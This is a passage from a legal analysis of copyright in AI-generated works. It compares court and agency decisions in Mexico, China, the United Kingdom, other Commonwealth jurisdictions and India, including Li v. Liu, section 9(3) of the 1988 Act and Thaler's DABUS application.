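The practical difference is smaller than headlines suggested, since a picture without copyright is free to copy either way. But people could easily have misread a declaration that all AI output belongs to the public as covering pictures that contain substantial human work or reproduce someone else's protected drawing.

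### How much human work is enough?

The judgment sets no threshold for works people make with AI's help. Hooper and colleagues read it as excluding AI creations that lack a substantive creative contribution from a human. Basham asks how much contribution would be enough, and doubts that anyone can draw a clear line. Goodrich says the justices require a person to do more than operate or configure the system, but the draft contains no such test.

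García Báez's case could have helped answer this question. He had supplied photographs of his own face, and INDAUTOR had asked what he contributed. The US Copyright Office would have asked whether the photographs were still visible in the avatar. Because he insisted that Leonardo was the creator, the Mexican authorities did not have to consider his own contribution. Thaler's similar insistence had much the same effect in the United States.

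Cedillo Molina mainly criticises the judgment for adding little to what the statute and treaties already provided. She also thinks the law should deal with companies' unauthorised and unpaid use of protected works to train AI before dealing with rights for the output. El Universal (2025), however, reported a favourable reception among intellectual-property experts.

Under the rules then in force, the reasons in a Chamber's judgment bound lower courts if four justices supported them. The Second Chamber had only four members, so a single dissent would have kept the ruling's reasons from binding those courts. Bonilla-López (2026) argues in *Improcedencia del recurso de revisión contra las sentencias de amparo directo* that nobody can appeal against judgments of this kind, which would make the decision final for García Báez. The ruling's interpretation of the constitution is less secure. Newly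 elected justices took office on 1 September 2025, four days after the judgment appeared, and the court no longer sits in Chambers, so the full court could take a different view in a later case.

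## How do Chinese courts protect some AI images without treating the AI as an author?

Gerald García Báez lost his case in Mexico partly because he told officials that an AI had created his avatar. Less than two years earlier, the user of a similar program had won a case in Beijing after claiming a generated picture as their own work. The Beijing judges protected the picture because they regarded the AI as a tool that the user had worked with. Chinese law, like Mexican law, does not accept a machine as an author. Under Article 11 of China's Copyright Law, the author is the natural person who creates the work. A company or other organisation also counts as the author when people create a work under its direction and to express its will, and it bears responsibility for the work.

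### How Li made the picture

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a dispute over a photograph-like portrait of a young woman at dusk. Li made the image on 24 February 2023 with Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, and posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu two days later with a tag that marked it as an AI illustration. On 2 March Liu, a blogger, used it to illustrate a poem. Liu's copy lacked the watermark with the user's number that Xiaohongshu adds to downloaded pictures. Li sued for 5,000 yuan and a public apology.

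Li gave the court a video that reconstructed the process:

1. Li chose a version of the model that another user had adapted to produce realistic Asian faces, and a smaller add-on model to adjust the style.
2. Li typed about 25 phrases describing the picture. They covered the type of image ("ultra-photorealistic"), the subject ("Japan idol", with reddish-brown plaits), the light ("golden hour") and photographic effects such as film grain.
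3. Li entered a negative prompt, which is a list of things the program should avoid. It had more than a hundred entries, such as "cartoon" and "missing fingers". Li wrote the first few and copied the rest from an online forum.
4. Li set the image height, the number of refining steps and how closely the program should follow the words. Li also set the seed, a number that determines the random noise from which the program starts. This produced a first picture.
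5. Li changed the weight of the add-on model and got a second picture, then changed the seed by one and got a third. Finally Li added nine more phrases, including "cool pose" and an instruction to look at the camera. The fourth picture was the one Li had posted.

*AI-generated Content* (Zhang and Li, 2026) credits the user with hundreds of prompts. That number is misleading because most of them came from the borrowed list, and the reconstruction contains only four pictures. Jason Allen prompted Midjourney far more often than this user did, and the U.S. Copyright Office still refused to register his image.

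### Why the judges called Li the author

Under Article 3 of the Copyright Law, a work is an intellectual achievement in literature, art or science that is original and has some form of expression. The three judges thought it obvious that the portrait was art and had a form, since it looked like any other photograph or painting. They focused on whether it was an intellectual achievement and whether it was original.

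An intellectual achievement needs the intellectual input of a natural person. The judges found that input in everything Li did from having the idea to choosing the final picture. Li designed how the woman would appear, chose and ordered the prompts, set the parameters, and picked the result that met Li's expectations.

Under Chinese law, a work is original if the author made it independently and it carries the author's personal expression. "Mechanical" results, which come out the same whoever follows the formula, do not qualify. The judges conceded that Stable Diffusion had basically "drawn" the lines and colours, and that this was very different from using a brush or drawing software. But they held that Li had designed the figure through the prompts and the layout through the parameters, and that the later adjustments showed aesthetic choice and personal judgment. At the hearing, Li changed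 individual prompts and settings and got different pictures. The judges concluded that different people would produce different images with the model, and that this one was therefore not mechanical.

The judges concluded too much from the demonstration. It shows that a user's settings affect the picture, but not that the user's choices determined what is in it, which is what the U.S. Copyright Office looks for. Li's change of seed is the clearest example. Changing the number by one gives a different picture, but nobody can predict what it will be, so the change expresses nothing. The Office would call it re-rolling the dice. Li did choose among the results, and choosing is a human act, but picking one of four pictures is a weak basis for owning everything in it.

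Zhang, Fan and Guo (2025), in *Digital Alchemy?*, accept that users of generative AI cannot precisely control the final form of the work. They still favour protection in some cases, and propose deciding which by the originality of the output and how much control the user had. The Beijing judges had also said that the answer depends on the case. In their view, the more a user's requests differ from other people's, and the more specifically they describe the picture's elements and composition, the more personal expression the result contains.

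The judges then considered a comparison that also appears in the US cases, between prompting an AI and commissioning a painting. The painter is normally the creator of a commissioned painting, even if the client set detailed requirements. The judges agreed that a person who prompts an AI resembles the client. But they said the major difference is that a painter has a will and puts their own choices into the picture, whereas generative models at the present stage have no free will and are not subjects in law. On this reasoning, the user is the only candidate for authorship and is creating with a tool.

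The U.S. Copyright Office used the same comparison against Allen and reached the opposite result. The Office's reasoning is stronger, because ruling out the painter as the author does not show that the client did the painting.

The judges filled the gap with a policy argument. They thought copyright's main purpose was to encourage creation, and that protecting people who use the newest tools would serve that purpose. They pointed to the camera, which took over work that once required great skill in drawing, and to smartphones, which require even less skill. They wrote that people do less of the work as tools improve, but that copyright can still apply.

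### A tool with no will of its own

The courts recognise machine agency only in a very modest sense. The judges accepted that the model can generate content by itself in response to different requests, which is autonomy. They denied that it has free will, which comes close to denying that it has intentions. They also denied it legal capacity, because under Chinese law only natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations can be authors, and the same three are the holders of rights under the Civil Code.

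The Beijing judges gave no evidence for denying that the model has free will, but the denial was essential to their result, unlike Judge Millett's remark that machines lack minds. If Stable Diffusion had a will and put its own choices into the portrait, it would be like the hired painter, and the comparison would count against Li. Article 11 would still prevent the model from being the author, so the portrait might have had no author. On this reasoning, Li would not have held the copyright if the judges had taken a stronger view of machine agency.

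The judges also ruled out the model's designers as authors. They had put intellectual effort into making a tool, but they did not intend to create this portrait, did not decide its content in advance and took no part in generating it. Their licence also disclaimed any rights in what users produced.

Li won 500 yuan, about 70 US dollars, which is the statutory minimum. Liu had argued that AI pictures are almost worthless, and showed the court an online offer of more than 12,000 AI images of beautiful women for 9.9 yuan. The judges said they could not tell whether those pictures were comparable to Li's. They ordered Liu to post an apology for at least 24 hours, because removing the watermark had violated Li's right to be named, a moral right. They also said that good faith and the public's right to know require users to label AI pictures clearly, and that Li's "AI illustration" tag was enough.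 Neither side appealed.

### Two earlier cases about text

Chinese judges had already dealt with machine-written text. In *Feilin v. Baidu* (2019), a law firm complained that an article it had written with the help of legal-database software had appeared on a Baidu platform without permission. The Beijing Internet Court protected the article because people at the firm had written it. But it held that a report the software generated automatically was not a work, because no natural person had created it.

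A district court in Shenzhen went further soon afterwards in the Dreamwriter case. In 2018, employees of the technology company Tencent used a program called Dreamwriter to produce a stock-market report, which ended with a note that the program had written it automatically. Another company copied the report. According to Zhang and Li, the judges found the creative work in the team's earlier choices of data types, conditions for triggering an article, templates and language materials. The gap in time between those choices and the finished text did not matter to the court, which awarded Tencent 1,500 yuan. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, considers Chinese courts notably bold in deciding whether such outputs have copyright.

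Tencent had a stronger claim than Li, because whoever writes a template chooses some of the words readers will see. The reasoning might even have helped Stephen Thaler if he had claimed the picture as his own work, since he also made his choices before the system ran.

### Judges begin to ask for proof

*China Trends and Developments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the rulings of 2023 and 2024 as relatively liberal. Courts in Changshu and Wuhan followed the Beijing court's reasoning and protected images whose makers had revised their prompts, adjusted parameters and chosen among results. In 2025 judges began to reject claims.

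The first of these, a designer named Feng, used AI in August 2023 to design a series of transparent chairs shaped like butterfly wings. She posted the pictures on Xiaohongshu and refused a company's offer to collaborate. The company then sold its own butterfly chair, and she sued. In April 2025 the People's Court in Zhangjiagang, a city near Shanghai, dismissed her claims, and an appeal court in Suzhou upheld the decision.

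The Zhangjiagang judges looked for "original intellectual input". Someone who only enters a prompt for a picture on a theme generally has no copyright, because the AI plays the dominant part. A user can qualify by refining the first result with further prompts and parameters, and by making personal choices and substantial contributions to elements such as layout, perspective, colour or line. Feng had kept no records of how she made her pictures, and when she tried to recreate one in court, the result differed greatly from the original. *A Chinese Court Finds That AI-Generated Images Are Not Protected by Copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the differences showed how random the outputs were, which Feng acknowledged.

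Zhang and Li think that both courts applied the same legal standard, and that the plaintiff Li won and Feng lost because of their evidence. That is mostly right, but the wording at least has become stricter, because the Zhangjiagang list includes contributions to colour and line, which the Beijing judges had conceded were the model's work. The evidence also depended on the software. Stable Diffusion returns the same picture when someone reuses the same model, words, settings and seed, so Li could rebuild the portrait exactly. An exact copy proves that Li used those settings, but it is weak evidence of how much of the portrait Li had imagined, since the picture depends on the random seed as much as on the prompts.

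The Beijing Internet Court took the same approach in a case that the National Law Review's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (2025) describes. Zhou, a content creator, said a former business partner had used an AI image of a crystal cat pendant without permission. The partner company replied that the two sides had worked together on the materials and prompts. Zhou had no generation records and offered a recreation made during the lawsuit. The recreation used a software function that generates descriptive words from an existing picture, so it could not show which prompts had produced the original. Zhou lost the case and the appeal.

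In *Li v. Liu* the judges were willing to find that Li made the portrait independently "in the absence of contrary evidence". In Zhou's case the court put the burden on the claimant, who must explain the creative idea, the prompts and how they selected and revised the image, and support this with evidence. Judge Wang Yanjie commented that the same rule applies to any copyright claim, but judges have to look more closely at what the person did because generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one. Wang advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches and records of revisions.

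The court had not abandoned its earlier ruling in *Li v. Liu*. Six days before it publicised Zhou's case, it republished that ruling as one of eight "typical cases" on AI. Chinese courts issue typical cases as guidance. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* notes that these cases do not bind other judges, and that those the Supreme People's Court has not selected may have limited authority. The Supreme People's Court had selected two of the eight, and *Li v. Liu* was not one of them.

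These rulings bring Chinese law closer to US law. Maya would probably lose in a Zhangjiagang court, as she would in Washington. Allen might have done better in a Beijing court, but he would have had to show the judges his prompts.

### Are prompts themselves a work?

The Huangpu District People's Court in Shanghai ruled on a copyright claim over AI prompts, not the images made with them. Barry Sookman's *Copyright in AI Prompts* (2026) dates the ruling to 6 November 2025. In 2022, the claimant had written six sets of English prompts for Midjourney, asking for jellyfish, butterflies, mushrooms and other natural subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha. The defendants posted nearly identical pictures, and the claimant found that another Midjourney account had entered the same prompts. The claimant argued that the prompts were literary works, like a screenplay.

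According to the National Law Review's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026), the judges rejected the claim because the prompts were unordered lists of common artistic terms without grammar, narrative or individual expression, because they conveyed ideas rather than expression, and because the claimant had not proved that the defendants controlled the other account. The judges also worried that copyright in short strings of keywords would restrict the use of ordinary language.

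The ruling is consistent with the result in *Li v. Liu*, because Li claimed copyright in the portrait, not the prompts. But it raises doubts about that case's reasoning, because Li's prompts were also a list of common terms. If such a list contains only ideas, Li's personal expression must have come from elsewhere, such as the parameters, the adjustments and the final choice. The U.S. Copyright Office similarly treats most prompts as ideas. However, the near-identical pictures suggest that a detailed prompt can control more of the result than the Office recognizes.

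### Detectors and bulk lawsuits

In a Guangzhou case, a claimant named Shi sued a college over an illustration for the Dragon Boat Festival, and the college argued in its defence that an AI had made the picture. It filed a report from a detection program that put the probability at 99.65% (王, 2026, *AI生成率达99.65%？*). *云端司法护航8年* (吴, 2026), a feature on the Guangzhou Internet Court's eighth anniversary, quotes Judge Li Junsong as explaining that a detection report is useful for reference but cannot by itself deprive a picture of protection, and that judges must still examine originality. The feature does not report who won. The judge's approach fits the earlier cases, because if AI pictures can be works, proof that someone used AI does not settle whether a picture is protected. It also protects human artists when detectors make mistakes.

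The same court has a practical reason to be wary of granting copyright easily. 吴 reports that it closed 712 copyright cases about AI-generated content in 2025. That year it received nearly 600 cases in which claimants sued in bulk over AI-generated pictures, and commercial enforcement companies brought about 70% of them. The court now refuses to support people who stockpile AI images mainly to make money from lawsuits. These figures make the incentive argument in *Li v. Liu* look weaker, since generating thousands of pictures costs very little and each might support a claim for at least 500 yuan.

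On 2 September 2026, MLex's *Chinese court sets layered originality test for AI copyright protection* reported that a court had developed a structured test for when AI-generated content reflects enough human creativity to be protected by copyright. It described the question as unsettled in judicial practice.

### Short dramas

Claimants have done better with short dramas, series of brief episodes that people watch on their phones. *China Court Decision On AI Copyright Creation And Copying* (Redfearn, 2026) describes China's first criminal verdict for infringing copyright in AI-generated content. Two people had used screen-recording software to copy more than 1,700 dramas made with a gaming company's AI tools, and had sold the copies cheaply online. A district court in Guangzhou fined them and sentenced them to eight months in prison, suspended for a year. The court rejected the defence that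 the dramas were unprotected automatic outputs, because their creators had supplied original scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts.

A court in Wuhan reached a similar result in a civil case in September 2026, according to 经视直播's *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026). A company had used AI to help make a 47-episode drama. Within a day of its release, another firm had copied the whole series, changed the title and inserted advertisements. The court held the second firm liable.

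These verdicts are harsher than any in the image cases, but they extend copyright less. Copyright covers a human-written script whatever tool turns it into video, and someone who copies an entire drama also copies its script. A US court could probably reach the same result by applying the Copyright Office's reasoning in *Zarya of the Dawn*. *Li v. Liu* is the harder case because the user's claim depended on a single generated picture.

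### The top court leaves the question open

China's national plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for exploring rules on who owns AI-generated output. The Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) cites that goal in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), which announces its first general guidance on AI disputes. The guidance, known as the Opinions, came out on 7 September 2026 and has 24 articles, many of them about liability for harm. None covers whether AI-generated content can have copyright.

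The omission was deliberate. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, told reporters that opinions had diverged greatly during drafting on both this question and the use of copyrighted works to train AI (刘, 2026, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*). The drafters' official commentary says that a work must be an original human creation expressed in some form, and that scholars and judges disagree on whether AI-generated content can meet those conditions (summarised in 安, 2026, *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*). The commentary adds that no country has yet made a rule on the question, which seems inconsistent with the United Kingdom's statute on computer-generated works.

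The disagreement is about how much a person must contribute, not whether a machine can be an author. The Opinions do settle the question of contribution for patents. A person who uses AI to make an invention is the inventor if they contributed creatively to its substantive features, and an invention without a substantial contribution from a natural person gets no patent. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, observes that the Opinions do not treat AI as a responsible legal actor either.

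*Li v. Liu* is an unappealed ruling by a court at the lowest level of the system, so other judges may depart from it. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the courts' newspaper, 人民法院报, reports that the drafters plan to guide lower courts through reference cases and an official question-and-answer service until they have enough experience to make a rule.

The court that decided *Li v. Liu* will have less say in whether AI images are protected. Under rules that took effect on 1 November 2025, online copyright disputes in general, including those about AI, return to local courts from the three internet courts in Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction* reported the change in October 2025 as a loss of jurisdiction over AI copyright cases, which is right in substance, although the rules do not single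 out AI. WIPO and 吴 also confirm the change. Cases already under way stayed where they were, and a provincial high court can still assign particular types of case to an internet court if the Supreme People's Court approves.

The top court said it wanted the internet courts to concentrate on new and complex disputes, such as those over data, and to leave traditional ones to other courts. China IP Law Update raised the possibility that the top court therefore considered the law on AI copyright settled. Eleven months later, the Opinions showed that it did not. New disputes over AI pictures now go mostly to ordinary local courts, which have no national rule to apply and lack the internet courts' long experience of such cases.

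## What does the United Kingdom's rule on works without a human author assume about the computer?

Li won in Beijing because the judges accepted that Li had created the portrait. A British court might have protected the portrait even without a human author, because the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* has a rule for such works. Parliament passed the Act decades before the public could use AI image generators.

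Under section 9 of the Act, the author is ordinarily the person who creates the work. For computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, section 9(3) makes the author whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary" to create the work. Section 178 defines a work as computer-generated if a computer produced it "in circumstances such that there is no human author". A picture can therefore have an author in law even though it has no human author. Ong (2025), in *The UK’s Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works*, treats this authorship as a legal fiction.

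The legal author gets less protection than an ordinary author. Copyright lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the computer made the work, instead of the author's life plus 70 years. The legal author also has no moral rights, so Li, who won an apology in Beijing, could not have claimed one under section 9(3).

The phrase about "arrangements" comes from the film industry. Section 9(2), as first enacted, defined the author of a film or sound recording as the person who undertook the arrangements necessary for making it. That person is normally the producer, who gets the copyright for organising and paying for the project, whether or not they shaped what the audience sees or hears. Section 9(3) applies the same test to computer-generated pictures and texts.

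### What Parliament thought it was doing

The previous statute, from 1956, required a literary, musical or artistic work to have an author. Hart (1988), who chaired the British Computer Society's copyright committee, reported "some doubt" in *Copyright and computer generated works* about whether a computer's output could have copyright. The courts had avoided the problem by looking hard for a human author. In *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post* (1985), a computer had generated grids of letters for a newspaper game. The judge held that the computer was "no more than a tool" and that the programmer was the author. According to A&O Shearman's *Ownership of AI-generated content in the UK* (2024), he thought crediting the machine was as unrealistic as crediting a pen.

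The government at first agreed that no special rule was needed. *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* (Goold, 2021) quotes the government's 1986 white paper, which found that the lack of such a rule caused no practical problems. In the government's view, an output did not deserve copyright if nobody had spent any skill or effort on it.

Eighteen months later, ministers introduced a bill with a special rule. An archival study, *Time to repeal section 9(3)* (2025), traces the rule to lobbyists who feared that the 1956 Act protected a computer's output only if a person had directly controlled its conception and execution. They asked for a separate right like the one for films and sound recordings. Parliament adopted the film producer's test but applied it to the kinds of work that must be original, and this caused most of the problems described below.

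Lord Young of Graffham, the trade secretary, presented the bill to the House of Lords on 12 November 1987. According to Hansard's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Bill* (1987), the official record of the debate, he said that computers might already be able to generate works "to which it would not be possible to ascribe human authorship". He believed the bill was the first copyright law anywhere to deal specifically with "the advent of artificial intelligence". Ministers had modest outputs in mind, such as statistical data, weather maps and the results of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The aim was to give investors in such systems confidence.

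Lord Young accepted that a computer could produce something valuable whose expression no person had supplied, whereas the American commission of 1978 saw the computer as an inert instrument. His view implies only a limited kind of autonomy. A program that turns temperature readings into a weather map could satisfy the rule's definition, although nobody thinks the program means anything by the map. In his speech, Lord Young did not attribute intentions to computers or propose that they should own property.

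Ministers also knew that the legal author would not be a creator. On 25 February 1988 Lord Beaverbrook, who was handling the bill for the government, moved an amendment to exclude moral rights in computer-generated works. According to Hansard, he explained that these rights reflect the personal nature of creative effort, and that whoever arranged for such a work "will not himself have made any personal, creative effort". The peers agreed without debate. That November, Lord Young added that the author would in many cases be a corporate body (Hansard, 1988). Under section 9(3), a company can be the author of a picture that no human made. A Mexican company cannot be an author, and on Judge Millett's reading an American employer becomes one only after a human has made the work.

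The Act assumes that a computer can do enough of the work to leave no human author, but cannot be the author itself. Parliament gave the copyright to a person because it wanted to protect investment, and an investor has to be someone who can own things.

### Who would own Maya's lighthouse?

Suppose one company runs the website where Maya typed her seven-word prompt, and another trained the model behind it. Maya and both companies might want the copyright.

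A British court would first ask whether the picture has a human author, because section 9(3) applies only if it does not. A&O Shearman's lawyers compare the user to someone who commissions a painting, as the US Copyright Office does. They think the user could be the author only by being so specific about layout, composition and style that the model became an extension of the user's hand. Maya's prompt is far less specific than that. A finding that the picture has no human author would end her claim in the United States, but in Britain it would allow her to rely on section 9(3), and the court would then ask who made the necessary arrangements.

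Maya decided to have this picture made and started the process. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the view that the author of a general-purpose system's output will usually be the person who entered the prompt. The 1987 debates give her claim some support. When peers discussed sound recordings, Lord Beaverbrook said that when a record company hires an independent studio, the company, not the studio, makes the necessary arrangements (Hansard (1987)). Maya is in roughly the record company's position, and the website is in the studio's. Her claim is weaker than the record company's, since a record company also finds the musicians and pays the bills, while Maya may have used a free account. But the Act sets no minimum effort or expense.

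**The developer** collected the training material and built the model, without which there would be no picture. The developer's best precedent is *Nova v Mazooma* (2006), the case that lawyers usually cite on section 9(3). Nova made a coin-operated video game based on pool and accused rival companies of copying it. The High Court had to decide who authored the images that the program assembled on screen during play. Mr Justice Kitchin held that, to the extent the images were computer-generated, their author was Nova's programmer, who had designed the table, the balls and the rules by which the program combined them. He found that the player, who affected each image by turning the cue and timing the shot, had contributed no artistic skill and made none of the arrangements.

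Nova lost anyway, because its rivals had taken only general ideas, so the ruling on authorship did not affect the result. That ruling also fits image generators poorly. The programmer had drawn the things that appeared on the screen, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model has never thought about Maya's lighthouse. Maya also chose the subject of her picture with her words, which the player did not do with the knob and button. The developer would have a stronger claim if it had built a program that only drew lighthouses from parts the developer had designed.

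**The website's owner** runs the computers, provides the interface and may add hidden instructions to every prompt. The picture depends on this work, but it also depends on the electricity supply, so being necessary isn't enough to make the owner the author. If the studio comparison holds, the owner's claim is weaker than Maya's. The owner would have a much stronger claim if there were no user, for example if it set the system to fill a picture library overnight.

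Maya probably has the best claim of the three, so she could stop the company that printed her lighthouse on mugs. In practice, contracts will often decide who owns the copyright, because the website's terms can transfer it to her or away from her, though in the United States there is little copyright to transfer.

No British court has decided such a case. English judges mentioned the rule only once in its first 30 years, according to the law journal JIPLP (2019). One reason is that the United Kingdom has no copyright register, so no official can refuse an application like Thaler's, and the question arises only when somebody sues. It nearly arose in *THJ v Sheridan*, about software that drew charts of financial risk. Both the software's developer and a user claimed the charts under section 9(3), as City Law Forum's *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works (CGW) in THJ Systems v Sheridan*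 (2024) points out. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held that the charts were ordinary works, because the developer had made creative choices about how they looked, so it did not have to decide between the section 9(3) claims. *Time to repeal section 9(3)* argues that decisions of this kind leave the section with fewer and fewer works to cover.

### Can a work with no author be original?

Section 9(3) names an author, but copyright protects a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work only if it is original. The Act does not explain how a work without a human author can meet that test.

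The difficulty was smaller in 1987. Lord Denning, a retired judge, told the House of Lords that "original" meant that the author had written the work and not copied it (Hansard (1987)). Lord Beaverbrook added that a work had to involve enough skill, knowledge, creative labour, taste or judgment, and another peer noted that courts had protected railway timetables. European Union law later made the test more personal. Since 2009 the EU's top court has asked whether a work is its author's "own intellectual creation", with free and creative choices that give it a personal touch. The Court of Appeal confirmed in *THJ* that this is still the British test after Brexit.

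Goold argues that if computer-generated works must be original, section 9(3) never applies. The person who supplies the originality is a human author with full copyright, so the work is not computer-generated. If these works need not be original, the section does have an effect, but Goold sees little justification for it, because copyright normally leaves unoriginal material free for everyone to use.

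Defenders of the section reply that judges do not lightly treat an Act of Parliament as pointless. Both A&O Shearman's lawyers and the government take this view, and they are probably right about what a court would do. But the argument shows only that some test of originality must exist, and commentators have proposed at least four:

- Andrés Guadamuz reads section 9(3) as an exception to the originality requirement.
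- Lionel Bently, a Cambridge law professor, suggests a different test for these works, such as whether the computer produced something new or did not copy.
- *Copinger*, a leading textbook, looks for skill and labour in the person who made the arrangements.
- *Laddie, Prescott and Vitoria*, another textbook, asks whether the work would be original if a human being had made it.

*Copinger*'s answer is hard to reconcile with Lord Beaverbrook's statement that this person makes no creative effort. As Goold argues, someone who did make a creative effort would be an ordinary author. The test in *Laddie* works better, and A&O Shearman's lawyers prefer it. Maya's lighthouse would pass and a plain triangle would fail, so the section would have an effect without protecting everything a computer produces. The test also focuses on the picture, whereas the US Copyright Office looks for a person's choices.

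A workable test does not explain why the law should protect these works. The lobbyists argued that people who pay for computer output need the same encouragement as people who pay for films. The government has now considered whether that is still true.

### The proposal to remove the protection

A consultation in 2021–22 had already asked whether the protection struck the right balance between rewarding investment in AI and other interests, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UKIPO's public consultation on AI and IP* (2022) explains. The government kept the rule because it had no evidence of harm. In a second consultation, from December 2024 to February 2025, the government stated in advance that it would prefer to remove the protection unless people showed that it did some good.

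The report of 18 March 2026 gives the results of the consultation, which drew 11,520 responses. Fewer than half dealt with computer-generated works. Most of those opposed keeping the current protection, and the report puts the figure at 78% of respondents to the online survey. The opponents thought works created solely by AI should have no protection, and many feared that such works would flood the market and compete with human artists.

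That figure is a poor guide to public opinion because most responses to the consultation came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated template letters. Wilkins (2026), in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, writes that most contributors supported removal, overlooking the majority who did not answer. Some opponents of the current rule wanted to change it rather than remove it, with a shorter term of two to ten years or a share of the rights for artists whose work had trained the model. A third of respondents answered a question about how removal would affect their own organisation. Of those, 41% expected a negative effect, and the most common worry was confusion.

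The government relied more on the consultation, which produced minimal evidence that anyone uses the protection or that it affects creativity and innovation. Few AI companies took much interest, and OpenAI said that removing the protection would not affect it because it claims no copyright in its systems' outputs. The government also argued in its report that copyright should encourage human creativity, and that investors no longer need the incentive because generated works, which were expensive in the 1980s, now cost almost nothing to make. It added that other rights now cover some of the material Parliament had in mind, such as compilations of weather data, and that the United States and China attract more AI investment than the United Kingdom without such a rule.

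The argument from cost is the best of these, because it addresses the purpose that ministers gave in 1987. The comparison with the United States and China proves little, since both have much larger economies and some Chinese courts protect AI images anyway. The lack of evidence that anyone uses the protection also proves less than it seems to. Where there is no register and people settle ownership by contract, a company could rely on the protection for years without leaving a public record.

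Removing the rule would put Maya's lighthouse picture in the public domain, but it would not limit British copyright to human creativity. Sound recordings and films do not have to be original in the sense that pictures do, so a recording of birdsong has copyright, and so does an AI-generated song or video. If Maya asked for a ten-second film of the lighthouse instead of a picture, someone would still own the copyright in the recording.

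The report did not itself change the law, because only Parliament can repeal section 9(3). *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026) notes that the government will keep the protection under review and make no immediate change. In June 2026, section 9(3) was still in force, and RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* (2026) still described repeal as a preferred option.

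### Is the British rule unique?

Several other countries have rules like the UK's. Goold cites the statutes of New Zealand and Ireland, the UK government's report lists India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore, and South Africa has a similar rule. RPC is therefore wrong to call the protection a "unique UK right", and Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* is wrong to report that no other jurisdiction's copyright law contains such a provision.

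| Jurisdiction | Provision | Who is the author of a computer-generated work | How the statute defines "computer-generated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Section 9(3), Act of 1988 | The person who undertakes the necessary arrangements | No human author |
| South Africa | Section 1, Act of 1978, as amended in 1992 | The same | No definition |
| New Zealand | Section 5(2)(a), Act of 1994 | The same | No human author |
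| India | Section 2(d)(vi), Act of 1957, as amended in 1994 | The person who causes the work to be created | No definition |
| Hong Kong | Section 11(3), Ordinance of 1997 | The same as in the United Kingdom | No human author |
| Ireland | Section 21(f), Act of 2000 | The same as in the United Kingdom | The author is not an individual |

Singapore does not belong on the government's list. Its statute has no equivalent clause, and in 2011 its Court of Appeal held that a work needs a human author.

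All of these rules came after the British one, in places whose copyright law descends from British law, and most of them repeat its wording. This suggests that legislators were borrowing a convenient clause, so the similarity is only weak evidence that six legislatures independently reached the same view of machines. Some details differ. Irish copyright in a computer-generated work lasts for 70 years from publication, while the British term is 50 years from making. Not all of these places are reconsidering the rule. Hong Kong's government reviewed its version in 2024 and proposed to keep it.

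How a law defines a computer-generated work could matter more than whom it names as the author. In the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Hong Kong, a claimant who relies on the rule must accept that the work had no human author. South African and Indian law do not state that condition, so a court there could treat a work as computer-generated even if a person had contributed creatively to it. India's clause also does not mention "arrangements" and treats the person who caused the work to be created as its author. The Indian registrar has now applied this clause to Thaler's picture.

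## What did India decide about the image the United States refused?

Under section 2(d)(vi) of India's Copyright Act 1957, the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". Stephen Thaler applied in 2022 to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" in India. He listed DABUS as the author and himself as the owner, much as he had in the United States.

The Copyright Office objected to the application in July 2023, saying that DABUS was not a legal person. Thaler's lawyers asked to move a hearing planned for March 2024 by ten days and heard nothing more for two years, so Thaler went to court. According to the Delhi High Court's *Dr. Stephen L. Thaler versus Union of India* (2026), the Office issued a new hearing notice the day before the judge took up the case. On 9 April 2026 the judge asked the Registrar of Copyrights to finish dealing with the application,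 preferably within eight weeks of the hearing.

Unnat Pandit, Registrar of India's Copyright Office, ruled on 31 August after three hearings. Pandit had appointed senior advocate Rajeshwari Hariharan as amicus curiae, a lawyer who assists a tribunal without representing either side. The order follows most of Hariharan's suggestions.

### Whose creativity makes a picture original?

The Copyright Office at first took a view of machines much like the one in the Mexican judgment. In a letter of 7 May it told Thaler that originality had to come from human intellectual effort, and that his picture came from a "non-conscious, statistical pattern completion process". Pandit dropped this objection in the order, writing that statistical processing and pattern recognition describe how a system produces an output and do not necessarily determine whether the output is copied or commonplace.

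India's test for originality comes from *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak* (2008), a Supreme Court case about a law publisher's edited versions of court judgments. A work need not be novel, but it must show a minimal degree of creativity, and the skill and judgment behind it must not be trivial or mechanical. Pandit found the tunnel picture original because it has a particular arrangement of forms, colours and tones, nobody had shown that it reproduced an earlier work, and its final form was not predetermined.

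The British textbook *Laddie* proposes a similar test, which is whether the work would be original if a person had made it. But Pandit also mentioned what Thaler had done. According to the order, a work can still be original without human intervention at the final stage if a person selected the inputs and configured and started a non-trivial process. It is unclear whether a picture that began with less human preparation would also count as original.

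In *Originality Without Authorship*, the law students Nanda and Subramanian (2026) doubt that the *Modak* test fits DABUS. India's Supreme Court spoke of consideration, discernment and choice, whereas DABUS varies its internal activity and keeps whatever passes a threshold. The students ask whether the court's words can describe a computation or only a person exercising judgment.

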